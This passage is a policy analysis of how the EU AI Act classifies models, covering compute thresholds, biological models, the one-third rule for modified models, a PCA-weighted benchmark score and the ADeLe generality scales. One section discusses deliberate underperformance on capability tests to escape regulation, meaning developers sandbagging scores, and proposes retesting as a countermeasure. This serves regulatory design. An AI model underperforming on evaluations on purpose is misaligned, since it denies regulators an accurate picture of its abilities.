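Restoring the old threshold would cover the largest models but probably few others. Epoch AI found that the top protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the top specialised protein models, such as AlphaFold. A threshold of 10^22 would cover more of the specialised models, but it would also cover many university laboratories. A training run of that size cost only about $7,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

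*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) describes data on more than 360 biological models. Compute and dataset sizes grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly afterwards, which suggests a compute threshold for biology would go out of date more slowly than one for chatbots. Fewer than 3% of the models had any safeguards, such as filtered training data or restricted access, although the most capable ones tended to have more. A law that covered only the largest models would therefore apply mainly to developers already more likely to take precautions.

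Safeguards can also make compute a poor guide to danger. Brixi and colleagues excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, from Evo 2's training data, then confirmed that the model did badly on tasks involving human viruses. Its scores did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect these viruses' proteins, and its attempts to generate the proteins were effectively random. The same model trained on unfiltered data would have used the same compute and might have done just as well on ClinVar. Distinguishing the two models would require a test of the hazardous ability itself.

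### General ability or a dangerous field

Evo 2 probably falls outside the EU law's duties for general-purpose models. It generates neither language nor images, so it does not meet the EU's criterion. A provider or the Commission could still argue that Evo 2 is general, because it predicts the effects of mutations, identifies parts of genes and generates whole genomes. But all these tasks involve DNA, and the Commission's treatment of weather models suggests that it would consider this range of tasks narrow.

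The EU's heaviest duties apply only to general-purpose models, so they don't cover a specialised biological model, however dangerous it may be. The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII could therefore help with a chatbot that also designs proteins, but probably not with a model that only designs proteins.

A definition based on a dangerous field can cover such a model. Lawmakers can define the field by training data, as in the US order, or by a test of ability. The data are easier to check, but a developer can change the mixture. If a developer trained a model the size of Evo 2 on the same 9.3 trillion tokens of DNA plus 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text, training would take 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Most of the data would no longer be biological, so the order's threshold for that model would have risen from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP, and the developer would not have had to report it.

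The next table compares the approaches on five hypothetical models. It assumes that each was trained with 10^24 FLOP and that the biology test measures a specific hazardous ability:

| Model | General ability | Mainly biological training data | Biology test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with little knowledge of biology | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Chatbot with hazardous biological ability | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
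| DNA model without the hazardous ability | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| DNA model with the hazardous ability | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Weather model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The biology test gives the best results here because the only danger in the example is biological. It would miss a chatbot that was excellent at cyberattacks but poor at biology, whereas a definition based on general ability would catch it. Lawmakers who define covered models by their ability in dangerous fields have to list those fields in advance and maintain a test for each. The tests also have to be narrow, because a high score on a medically useful skill, such as the one ClinVar measures, would be a bad reason to put a model under safety rules.

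A broad definition needs tests in many subjects, but nobody has to predict which ability will turn out to be harmful. It therefore suits duties that apply whatever the danger, such as documenting a model for the companies that build on it. Security measures against biological misuse could depend on the narrow test, for chatbots and DNA models alike. A law can use both definitions if it attaches different duties to each.

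### The one-third rule for modified models

Many models acquire their final purpose only after release. In genomics, developers typically fine-tune a model trained on large amounts of DNA, using a small, labelled dataset for a particular task, as *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains. Companies adapt language models in much the same way, and the law then has to determine who is responsible for the result.

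The European Commission treats every later version of a model as the same model if the original provider makes the changes. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. Its *General FAQ* presents this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach.

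The Commission chose a fraction because a given amount of new data takes more compute to process in a larger model. If the company updates all N parameters, trains on d new tokens, and the original training used D tokens, the 6ND formula gives:

compute for the modification / original compute = 6Nd / 6ND = d / D

The rule therefore in effect compares quantities of training data. Llama 3.1 70B was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, so a company would have to train it on more than 5 trillion new ones. When DeepSeek taught smaller models to imitate R1, it used at most about 79 billion tokens, counting three passes through the examples. That is about 0.5% of 15 trillion.

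A company that exceeds the threshold must document its modification and the data it used, but not the whole original model. If the original had systemic risk, the modified version is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties.

If a company neither knows nor can estimate the original model's compute, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold: 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. For a model like V3, a third of the true figure is 1.1 × 10^24, which is 33 times the 3.3 × 10^22 limit. A company that used 2 × 10^23 FLOP to modify such a model would therefore be exempt if it knew the original figure, but would become a provider if it didn't.

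### Measuring changed behaviour

The Commission bases the one-third rule on what it expects, which is that modifications of this size will change a model significantly. Its guidelines contain no measurements to support that fraction, and the Commission admits that few modifications may currently reach it. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes testing the model before and after the change.

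Their preferred method measures both versions in the same four areas of ability as the Centre's study of generality, then adds up the differences:

distance = |change in area 1| + |change in area 2| + |change in area 3| + |change in area 4|

A gain and a loss both count as changes, so they cannot cancel out. If two companies, one after the other, improve the same ability by 10 and 15 points, the model ends up 25 points from the original. A regulator that always compared a model with the original could therefore detect a large change made in small steps.

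The other method compares answers to individual questions. Two versions may both get 80% right but make different mistakes. The researchers use a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both versions score 80% on questions with four options and choose the same option 90% of the time. Independent models would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. CAPA is then (0.900 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A value of 1 would mean the versions always agreed.

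Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the method that compares abilities because general-purpose models are supposed to handle many tasks. They set no threshold for either method and consider that choice a policy decision.

The step from V3 to R1 shows how the one-third rule and a behavioural test can disagree. DeepSeek made both models, so the Commission would not treat R1 as another company's modification. But suppose that an outside company had done the same work:

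- **Compute:** One third of V3's training compute is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The extra training took 2.1 × 10^23 by the chip-hour estimate, or about 6.6 × 10^23 if it was 20% of the original. On either figure, the company would not become a provider.
- **Behaviour:** Compared with the ordinary V3, R1 scored 40.6 points higher in competition mathematics, 12.4 in science, 7.2 in software repairs and 2.3 in academic knowledge. The total distance is 62.5 points, so with a threshold of 40, R1 would count as a new model.

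These four benchmarks only stand in for the researchers' four areas of ability, and a threshold of 80 would have reversed the result. Still, the model's mathematics score doubled, and it would be odd to call that an insignificant change in capability.

The rules can also conflict in the opposite direction. If a company trained V3 on another 6 trillion tokens of similar web text, it would use 41% of the original compute and become a provider, even if the scores barely changed. That result makes sense for copyright because the original provider would know nothing about the added text, which is one of the Commission's reasons for the rule. Compute is a reasonable trigger for duties about training data, but a behavioural test is better suited to duties about safety.

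Some modifications, such as quantisation, use no training compute. Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, but this can make it less accurate. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest quantising several models to different degrees and measuring how their abilities change. Similar experiments with fine-tuning could show whether one third is a sensible fraction, or whether different training methods need different limits.

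Even the distance between ability profiles could miss a small but dangerous change. If a company fine-tuned a chatbot in one hazardous area of biology, the chatbot's scores in four broad areas might hardly move. Comparing answers to individual questions would help only if the test included that area. A regulator worried about such changes would need to repeat the narrow hazard tests after fine-tuning, even when the company had used very little compute. Evo 2's developers warn that further training might undo the effect of the missing virus data, but the EU's rule does not cover such models because it applies only to those that were general-purpose to begin with.

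## October 2025: a weighted benchmark score for the most capable models

The EU's heaviest duties depend on whether a model matches the most advanced ones, but Article 51 of the AI Act sets no benchmark score for that. On 10 October 2025, the Joint Research Centre published a method for setting one. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number and compares it with the number for a reference model, an existing model that the regulator judges to be borderline. Like the Centre's other outside studies, the paper does not represent the Commission's position, and it leaves open whether the method would be suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

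### Choosing the benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest five criteria for the benchmarks, several with a number attached:

| Criterion | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Accepted | For example, more than 100 citations, or regular use by leading developers to compare models |
| General | Measures general ability, or adds a skill that the rest of the set lacks |
| Unsaturated | Fails if the three most capable models are within 1 percentage point of the maximum |
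| Public | Developers can obtain every question and run the test themselves |
| Cheap | Costs no more than about $1,000 to run and takes one skilled person no more than three days |

The body that selects the benchmarks could use different numbers. It could also lower the assumed maximum score for a test whose answer key contains errors, since even a perfect model would lose points on it.

The saturation rule is lenient. HumanEval passes it with top three scores of 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9% in the study's data, although Hobbhahn and colleagues think the test may have stopped separating the leading models by May 2025. The citation rule favours older tests, because a new one needs time to collect 100 citations. Older public tests are also more likely to have leaked into training data. As a remedy, the study suggests hidden question sets and an expert group that could commission new benchmarks.

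Its suggested set has six:

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge, with ten options per question where MMLU has four |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes |
| MATH level 5 | The hardest of five levels of mathematics problems |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 of its 500 tasks | Repairing real software |
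| MLE-bench Lite | Machine-learning engineering |

In the last two, the model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools. Hobbhahn and colleagues would give it a command line, a Python environment and a file editor.

Cutting SWE-bench Verified to 50 tasks saves money but makes each task worth two points. For a model that solves half the tasks, the standard error (how far chance typically moves a score) rises from 2.2 points to 7.1, so a regulator could detect only large differences. The study's worked example avoids this problem by using only the first four benchmarks, but none of them tests agents.

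### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) combines the scores. With two benchmarks, each model can be plotted as a dot on a chart, with its MMLU-Pro score on one axis and its HumanEval score on the other. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the other, so the dots form a long, narrow cloud. PCA fits a line along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on that line is its first principal component. With four benchmarks, PCA does the same in four dimensions.

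Some benchmarks spread models out more than others, so the analyst first puts them all on a common scale. If x is a model's score on a benchmark, m the average for all models and s the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average), the model's overall score is:

score = sum over the benchmarks of a × (x − m) / s

PCA sets the weights a so that the overall scores vary as much as possible across models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. A model that is exactly average on every benchmark gets an overall score of 0.

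How much one number can capture depends on how closely the benchmarks agree. If every pair of p benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component explains this share of the variance:

share = (1 + (p − 1) × r) / p

With four benchmarks and a correlation of 0.59, the first component explains 69% of the variance, the same share Hobbhahn and colleagues found. Their second and third components explain 18% and 6%.

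They took the method from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, who applied PCA to 77 models from 21 families and eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. Within a family of similarly trained models, such as Llama 2, the first component rose in an almost straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

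component ≈ θ × log(compute) + ν

Each family has its own θ and ν, because some developers get more ability from the same compute. The component should therefore sort models from different developers better than compute does.

Ruan and colleagues also checked whether the components could predict other abilities. In one experiment they fitted their equations to the 47 models with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and predicted the results of 30 larger ones on tasks such as unscrambling words. Predictions based on the components had much smaller errors than those based on training compute. The predictions they registered in May 2024 were also accurate for models released later, including Llama 3.1 405B.

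Hobbhahn and colleagues use PCA for a different purpose than Ruan and colleagues, who kept three components and used them to predict performance. The proposed legal test keeps only the first component and sets a threshold on it. Ruan and colleagues also warned that they had not accounted for leaked benchmark questions or studied intensive computation per answer, which reasoning models use heavily.

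### The formula for two models near the line

Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the four benchmarks on 33 models and obtained this formula:

score = 2.60 × P + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

P is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA Diamond, L on MATH level 5 and H on HumanEval, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

GPQA Diamond has the largest weight because the models' scores on it are closer together than on the other benchmarks. The formula implies that one standard deviation is about 15 points on GPQA Diamond and 24 on HumanEval, so a single point counts for more on GPQA Diamond. Once the benchmarks are on a common scale, each has between 23% and 26% of the total weight.

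For illustration, the study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model. The formula gives these results for GPT-4o and for Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral:

- GPT-4o: 2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 = 0.98
- Mistral Large: 2.60 × 0.697 + 3.27 × 0.419 + 2.30 × 0.556 + 1.98 × 0.866 − 5.25 = 0.93

Unrounded weights give 0.99 and 0.94, so the threshold is 0.99 and Mistral Large falls just short of it. Mistral Large beats GPT-4o by 8 points in mathematics but does slightly worse on the other three tests.

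Mistral Large would reach the threshold with another 1.6 points on GPQA Diamond. The test has 198 questions, so four more correct answers, or two points, would be enough. The proposed procedure averages three runs at a setting that makes a model's answers vary, so chance alone could still shift the GPQA score by up to about two points. A regulator would need a margin around the threshold, or more runs for any model close to it.

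Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, in which the regulator averages the four scores with equal weights or chooses the weights itself. Equal weights are easier to explain and produce the same order, with GPT-4o at 63.8% and Mistral Large at 63.5%. The result changes little because PCA also gave the benchmarks nearly equal weight.

### Compute and the score compared

The new score can fill the two-by-two table of compute and capability with real models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same parameter and token counts as DeepSeek's later paper on R1, so the estimate of V3's training compute does not need to change.

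| | Score below 0.99 | Score of 0.99 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute above 10^25 FLOP** | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25, score 0.52) | Possibly GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not published its compute |
| **Compute below 10^25 FLOP** | Llama 3.1 70B (6.3 × 10^24, score −0.02) | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24, score 1.83) |

If GPT-4o is the right reference model, the EU's compute presumption misclassifies two of these models. It covers Llama 3.1 405B, which scores well below GPT-4o, and leaves out DeepSeek-V3, which scores well above it.

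The choice of reference model matters more than anything in the formula. Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o. Choosing o1-preview instead would set the threshold at 2.79, which only o1-preview and o3-mini would reach. DeepSeek-V3 would fall below it, so its exclusion under the compute presumption would be correct. Hobbhahn and colleagues call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice and suggest that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. They leave the decision to the regulator because it depends on law, policy and risk.

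Under the proposal, the threshold and the benchmarks would be reviewed every six months. The threshold should fall between the weakest model the regulator counts among the most advanced and the strongest one it doesn't. As the threshold rose, older models would lose their status. This fits the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities better than a fixed number of operations does.

The test set-up can also change a result. Hobbhahn and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 405B at 35.9% on GPQA Diamond, whereas *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 51.1% on GPQA. The two tests may have used different questions as well as different prompts. Putting Meta's figure into the formula raises the model's score from 0.52 to 1.02, just above the threshold. But Meta also reports a higher GPQA score for GPT-4o, 53.6% against the study's 43.9%, and using that would raise the threshold to 1.31, above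 Llama's score. It is therefore unsafe for a regulator to mix developers' published scores with its own, and it has to test the reference model exactly as it tests the others.

Ruan and colleagues suggest expressing a model's score as the compute that a model from a standard family would have needed to match it. This would make scores easier to compare with existing laws, but it requires more data than the study's table contains. A straight line through the scores of the three Llama 3.1 models matches DeepSeek-V3 to a Llama model trained on about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, while a line through only the two larger models gives 2.8 × 10^27.

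### The three-step test

To spare developers the expense of testing models that are clearly too weak, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose three steps, with percentages that they describe as illustrative:

1. Run MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% is out.
2. Run GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5. The cut-offs are 40% and 45%.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks and calculate the weighted score.

Of the 33 models, 14 pass the first step. If a model has to reach both cut-offs in the second step, that step removes Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Llama 3.1 405B just reaches the mathematics cut-off, with 45.2%, but misses the science cut-off. The rule's wording leaves unclear whether failing one of the two tests is enough to exclude a model. If it isn't, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Opus go on to the third step, but their weighted scores are too low to reach the threshold.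 Nine models reach it, and the same nine would do so without the first two steps.

The shortcut therefore works on this sample, but it could exclude a capable model with uneven abilities. Suppose a small model, trained on a stronger model's answers, scores 64% on MMLU-Pro, 62% on GPQA Diamond, 94% on MATH level 5 and 90% on HumanEval. Its weighted score would be 2.39, far above GPT-4o's, but it would fail the first step by one point. GPT-4o is only 2.6 points above the mathematics cut-off. Cut-offs meant to remove models with no chance of qualifying should be much further below the reference model's scores.

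Developers below the compute threshold could complete the first step cheaply, and most already run MMLU-Pro, so the test is a practical way to look for models like DeepSeek-V3. It cannot replace early notice based on compute, and a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous. In a companion study from the Centre, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) describe a use for such a score in which regulators would require costly safety tests only for models that reach a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses.

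### Robustness checks

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked how much the ranking changes when they disturb the data. They measured this with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means that the two rankings are identical. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.966 means that nine pairs are in the opposite order in the two rankings.

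| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 points | 0.966 |
| Noise of 5 points | 0.913 |
| One of the four benchmarks removed | 0.913 to 0.932 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.799 to 0.883 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed at random | 0.978 on average |
| 30 of the 33 models removed at random | 0.813 on average |

The ranking changes little when different models are used to set the weights. It depends more on which benchmarks are included, but removing any one of them leaves most of the order unchanged.

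The study concludes from this that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. That is fair for ranking models, but a legal test has to classify each model correctly as above or below a threshold. Noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark, the smallest amount tested, gives the weighted score a standard deviation of 0.13. With the threshold fixed at 0.99, Mistral Large would then have about a 35% chance of crossing it. Such a crossing would barely change Kendall's tau, because a model swapping places with its neighbour affects only one pair in 528. It would be more useful to count how often each model's legal status changes.

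### DeepSeek-R1 and other faulty results

DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, came 31st out of 33 with a score of −2.66. The test set-up allowed too few tokens for its long reasoning, so it repeatedly ran out before giving an answer. It scored 7.1% on GPQA Diamond, far below the 25% expected from guessing and the 71.5% that DeepSeek reported. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the fault and describe the whole exercise as a proof of concept.

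Other rows have similar problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, got 80.5% on HumanEval but only 1.5% on GPQA Diamond. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has the third-highest mathematics score in the table, slightly ahead of o1-preview, despite scoring 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. Both Llama 2 models have 39.3% on GPQA Diamond, exactly the average of the other models, so those two figures are probably among the few missing results that the researchers estimated statistically.

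Bad rows also affect the other models' scores, because PCA calculates the weights from the whole table. Without DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and the two Llama 2 models, the standard deviation falls from 20 points to 12 on MMLU-Pro, but only from 15 to 13 on GPQA Diamond. MMLU-Pro would then probably replace GPQA Diamond as the benchmark with the largest weight. The order of the models might change little, as the robustness checks suggest, but the formula and the threshold would both change. A regulator should clean the table before publishing a formula that developers have to use.

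A program could easily catch some of these errors by flagging any multiple-choice score below chance and any test with many unfinished answers. The regulator could then repeat the run with a higher token limit. The study's proposed procedure specifies the prompt, the randomness setting and the number of runs, but no minimum token limit. Without one, a developer could follow the procedure and still get a falsely low score for a capable model.

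### Text-only tests

All six benchmarks require answers in text or code. A text-to-image model cannot take them, and a chatbot would not score higher for learning to interpret X-rays or speak fluently. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as general as the models and benchmarks in the table. Programming tests, they note, would be useless for assessing ability in biology.

Adding an image test is hard because PCA works best when every model has a score on every test. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 versions of recent models on 12 benchmarks. The original data included one test with images, but requiring it would have reduced the sample to at most 66, so Zhu left it out of the main analysis. Estimating the missing scores would be worse for a legal test, because it would give a text-only model an image score based on its performance on text, even though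 it cannot process images.

A regulator could instead build a separate table for each modality, which would fit the AI Act's mention of thresholds "for each modality". Scores from different tables would not be comparable, since zero would mean an average image generator in one table and an average chatbot in another. Each table would also need its own reference model and enough competing models for the weights to be stable.

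### Whether one number is enough

Several studies find that one dimension dominates benchmark results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks to a single factor. Zhu finds that the first component explains 79.4% of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single dimension approximates results on 39 benchmarks well.

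Researchers disagree about what the dimension means. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it largely stands in for model size. He analysed the results of 4,395 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The first component explained at least 73% of the variance in every run, and in a typical run, size accounted for about half of the differences between models on that component. If the weighted score mostly measured size, it would add little to a compute threshold. But the score also measures something else, since DeepSeek-V3 beats Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of its active parameters.

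For newer models, release date may matter more. In Zhu's data, it accounted for about half of the variation in the dominant factor, and adding compute explained little more. This is less of a problem for the EU than it would be for a psychologist, because the law is meant to identify the most advanced models, which are usually recent. But a regulator could partly predict the result from release dates, without running any tests.

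Kearns also objects that PCA treats random errors in the scores as real differences in ability. His alternative separates the two and takes model size into account. It predicted results on unfamiliar tasks better in 12 of 19 cases, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47 for the PCA method. But a difference that large could easily arise by chance, so regulators have no strong reason to switch based on his experiment. His method also needs parameter counts, which many leading developers keep secret.

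A single number can lose useful information even when it explains most of the variance. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the others. Three factors predicted the four benchmarks of paid or agentic work slightly better than one factor did with the simpler statistical methods, which also gave the smallest errors. One factor did better with methods based on decision trees. Using one number therefore probably loses little when ranking ordinary chatbots, but it could lose more for a model with one outstanding ability, which a weighted average would dilute.

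The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who prefer to define abilities in advance, raises a deeper objection. They argue that these statistical methods suit people better than AI models, because the range of human abilities changes little from one generation to the next. PCA detects only differences between the models in the table. If they all became equally good at persuading people, persuasion would drop out of the score, however dangerous it was. An ability that all of them lacked would also be missing from the score until a new model acquired it.

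As evidence of instability, the ADeLe Team notes that earlier studies found one, two or three underlying abilities, depending on the models and tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that rankings of models tend to carry over from one benchmark to another. They also recommend writing any policy so that the regulator can replace the method when a better one appears. Their defence is stronger when the goal is only to find the leading models, since a ranking can be reliable even if nobody knows how many abilities lie behind it. The defence doesn't address dangerous abilities that the benchmarks leave out.

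### Incentives to score low

A capability threshold gives some developers a reason to score low, as Heim and Koessler warned. Hobbhahn and colleagues have several replies:

- Customers read the same benchmarks, so a low score would damage the developer's reputation.
- The rules should forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the result. Statistical checks or whistleblowers could expose violations.
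- A detailed procedure leaves little room for weak prompts in the question-and-answer tests, though more in the tests of agents.
- If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the methods the developer says it used, the regulator's result should count.

The argument about reputation is weakest for a developer near the threshold, which might have to give up only a few points to fall below it. The argument also assumes that customers see the official score. A company could report a poor result from the prescribed test and advertise a much better one from a set-up with more reasoning time, and both could be accurate.

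The three-step test strengthens the incentive to underperform. To get below 0.99 by doing worse on a single benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 would have to lose about 26 points on GPQA Diamond, which would look suspicious. It could fail the first step by losing just over 11 points on MMLU-Pro. A regulator could reduce this incentive by choosing a few models at random for the full set of tests, whatever their MMLU-Pro scores.

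Retesting is the most convincing of the replies because it doesn't require proving what the developer intended. DeepSeek-R1's result shows how much an honest mistake can look like deliberate underperformance. In either case, the remedy is to run the test again with enough tokens.

### The industry request for an optional route

Some companies covered by the rules have asked for capability tests. In October 2023, while EU lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, Google (2023) argued that any extra tier for foundation models should depend on measured performance, not on compute, user numbers or training data. It wanted the tests to be worked out through voluntary codes or similar forums.

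*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a later and more cautious request, accepts compute as an imperfect measure for now and asks for an optional capability-based alternative. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the document to the economics ministry on 23 June 2025. The company gave three reasons for not relying entirely on benchmarks: they saturate, new ones keep replacing them, and no standard method exists. It also wanted the EU to raise the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

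Microsoft proposed six categories of tests for comparing a modified model with the original: general reasoning, science and mathematics, long texts, autonomy and tool use, software engineering, and understanding of images and video. The last would fill a gap in the Centre's set. However, under Microsoft's proposal, a modified model would pass if it did no better than the original in a majority of the relevant categories. If all six were relevant, a model could improve greatly in autonomy and software engineering and still pass because it had not improved in the other four.

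An optional route would also correct only one of the two errors in the compute threshold. The developer of a model like Llama 3.1 405B would use it, because a score of 0.52 could free the model from the heavier duties. The developer of a model like DeepSeek-V3 would have no reason to, because the model is already below the threshold and a score of 1.83 could only add obligations. To cover such models, the regulator would have to require at least the first, cheap test for some models below 10^25 FLOP, or run it itself.

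## October 2025: measuring whether a model is general

The EU's lower tier of duties depends on whether a model is general, not on how capable it is relative to others, so it can cover a chatbot far behind the leaders but not the world's best weather model. Burden and colleagues propose measuring generality directly, in the same collection as the weighted score for high-impact capabilities. The AI Act requires competence in "a wide range of distinct tasks", but tasks are hard to count, as the example of 500 video games shows. The researchers therefore measure a few abilities that many tasks share, and would treat a model as general if it does well enough across them.

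### From 14 abilities to four

For the test of generality, Burden and colleagues use four of the 14 abilities that Tolan and colleagues listed in a 2021 study of AI and work. That list drew on psychologists' classifications of human intelligence. ADeLe, the measuring method Burden and colleagues recommend, has scales for seven of the 14.

| Ability | Kept for the generality test | Measured by ADeLe |
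|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | Yes | Yes |
| Comprehension and expression | Yes | Yes |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Yes | Yes |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Navigation | No | Yes, as spatial reasoning |
| Modelling other minds and social interaction | No | Yes |
| Metacognition (judging one's own knowledge) | No | Yes |
| Visual processing | No | No |
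| Auditory processing | No | No |
| Memory | No | No |
| Sensorimotor interaction | No | No |
| Planning and sequential action | No | No |
| Communication | No | No |
| Emotion and self-control | No | No |

The shorter list saves developers work, and Burden and colleagues accept that other choices would be defensible. They argue that a model can be general without mastering all 14 abilities, and give the example of sensorimotor interaction, which a robot needs but many intellectually demanding tasks do not require. They give no separate reason for leaving out vision and hearing.

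The same argument works for those two up to a point, but it shows only that vision should not be compulsory. A text-only chatbot can draft contracts and write programs without seeing or hearing, so a test that required vision would wrongly exclude it. A voice assistant can still show its reasoning aloud, because the framework tests each model in its strongest modality. A rule that required any four of five abilities could count vision in a model's favour without penalising the chatbot.

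ADeLe also has no ready-made questions for the image and video generators that the Commission's July guidelines include. Its first version contains only text, and its developers dropped auditory processing because they wanted abilities that apply to language models.

The omission of planning is harder to defend, since companies increasingly sell models as agents that carry out long tasks. Burden and colleagues reply that the benchmarks already require a model to act, because it has to complete the tasks it receives. But most of those tasks are exam questions, so completing them is a weak substitute for a test of planning.

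### How ADeLe measures an ability

ADeLe stands for Annotated Demand Levels. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, introduced it with 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. About a third of the questions come from MMLU-Pro, according to the list in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. The method has four steps:

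1. **Rate the questions.** A written guide describes what a question at each level, from 0 to 5 and above, demands of an ability, with three examples per level. GPT-4o used these guides to rate every question on 18 scales, which cover abilities, subject knowledge, and how unusual or time-consuming a question is.
2. **Run the model** on all the questions.
3. **Isolate one ability.** For each level of that ability, the researchers keep only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. Otherwise, a model that knew no chemistry could fail an easy sum about molecules and appear to be bad at arithmetic.
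4. **Find the halfway point.** The researchers calculate the share of correct answers at each level and fit an S-shaped curve through the results. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

For instance, somebody moves a child's marble without her seeing. Predicting that she will look for it where she left it might be level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

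The curve has this form:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (d − a)))

Here d is the level of demand, a is the model's ability and k sets how steeply the success rate falls as demand rises. If a is 4 and k is 1.5, the model succeeds on 82% of questions at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 18% at level 5.

The number of hard questions in a test affects the result much less than it affects an ordinary score. Zhou and colleagues selected 3,786 questions to measure Llama 3.1 405B's knowledge of natural science. It answered 62% correctly, and its ability was 4.3. If they had included each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times, its percentage would have fallen below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would have stayed the same. Unlike the weighted score, the ability also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers test.

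The ratings seem sound. Five people rated a sample of questions and then agreed on common ratings, and GPT-4o's average agreement with those was 0.86 out of 1. But the questions are spread unevenly across abilities. A chart in the ADeLe Team's 2026 article shows that the curves for verbal expression, one half of the comprehension and expression ability, are based on only 290 questions.

The scale is also weak at the top because the battery has few very hard questions, and the strongest models still answer many of the level 5 questions correctly. To make the curve fall eventually, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and give it half the total weight. Ability scores above 5 therefore depend partly on that assumption. This hardly affects a pass mark of 4, but it would matter if a regulator raised the mark as models improved.

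Because scoring uses the halfway point, "competently" here means a 50% success rate. A model with an ability of exactly 4 fails half the questions at level 4. A regulator that wanted 80% reliability could use the 80% point on the same curve instead. With k at 1.5, this would lower every model's score by 0.9 of a level.

### Calibrating the scale to people

Level 4 on one scale is not automatically comparable to level 4 on another. Burden and colleagues suggest tying both scales to human performance, so that about one person in 10^L can solve a question at level L. About one person in 100 could solve a level 2 question, and one in 1,000 a level 3 question.

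For easy questions, this takes only a few dozen answers each from people recruited online. But at level 4, 10,000 people would give one correct answer on average, and there is a 37% chance that none of them would succeed. Estimating the success rate on a single question to within about 10% would take roughly 100 successes, which would require a million people at level 4 and ten million at level 5.

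Burden and colleagues acknowledge that this is infeasible and suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting experts for the hardest ones. Experts can show that a question is solvable, but their success rate is weak evidence of how rare the ability is among people in general. The choice of population is a problem at every level, since university students and randomly chosen adults would give very different results.

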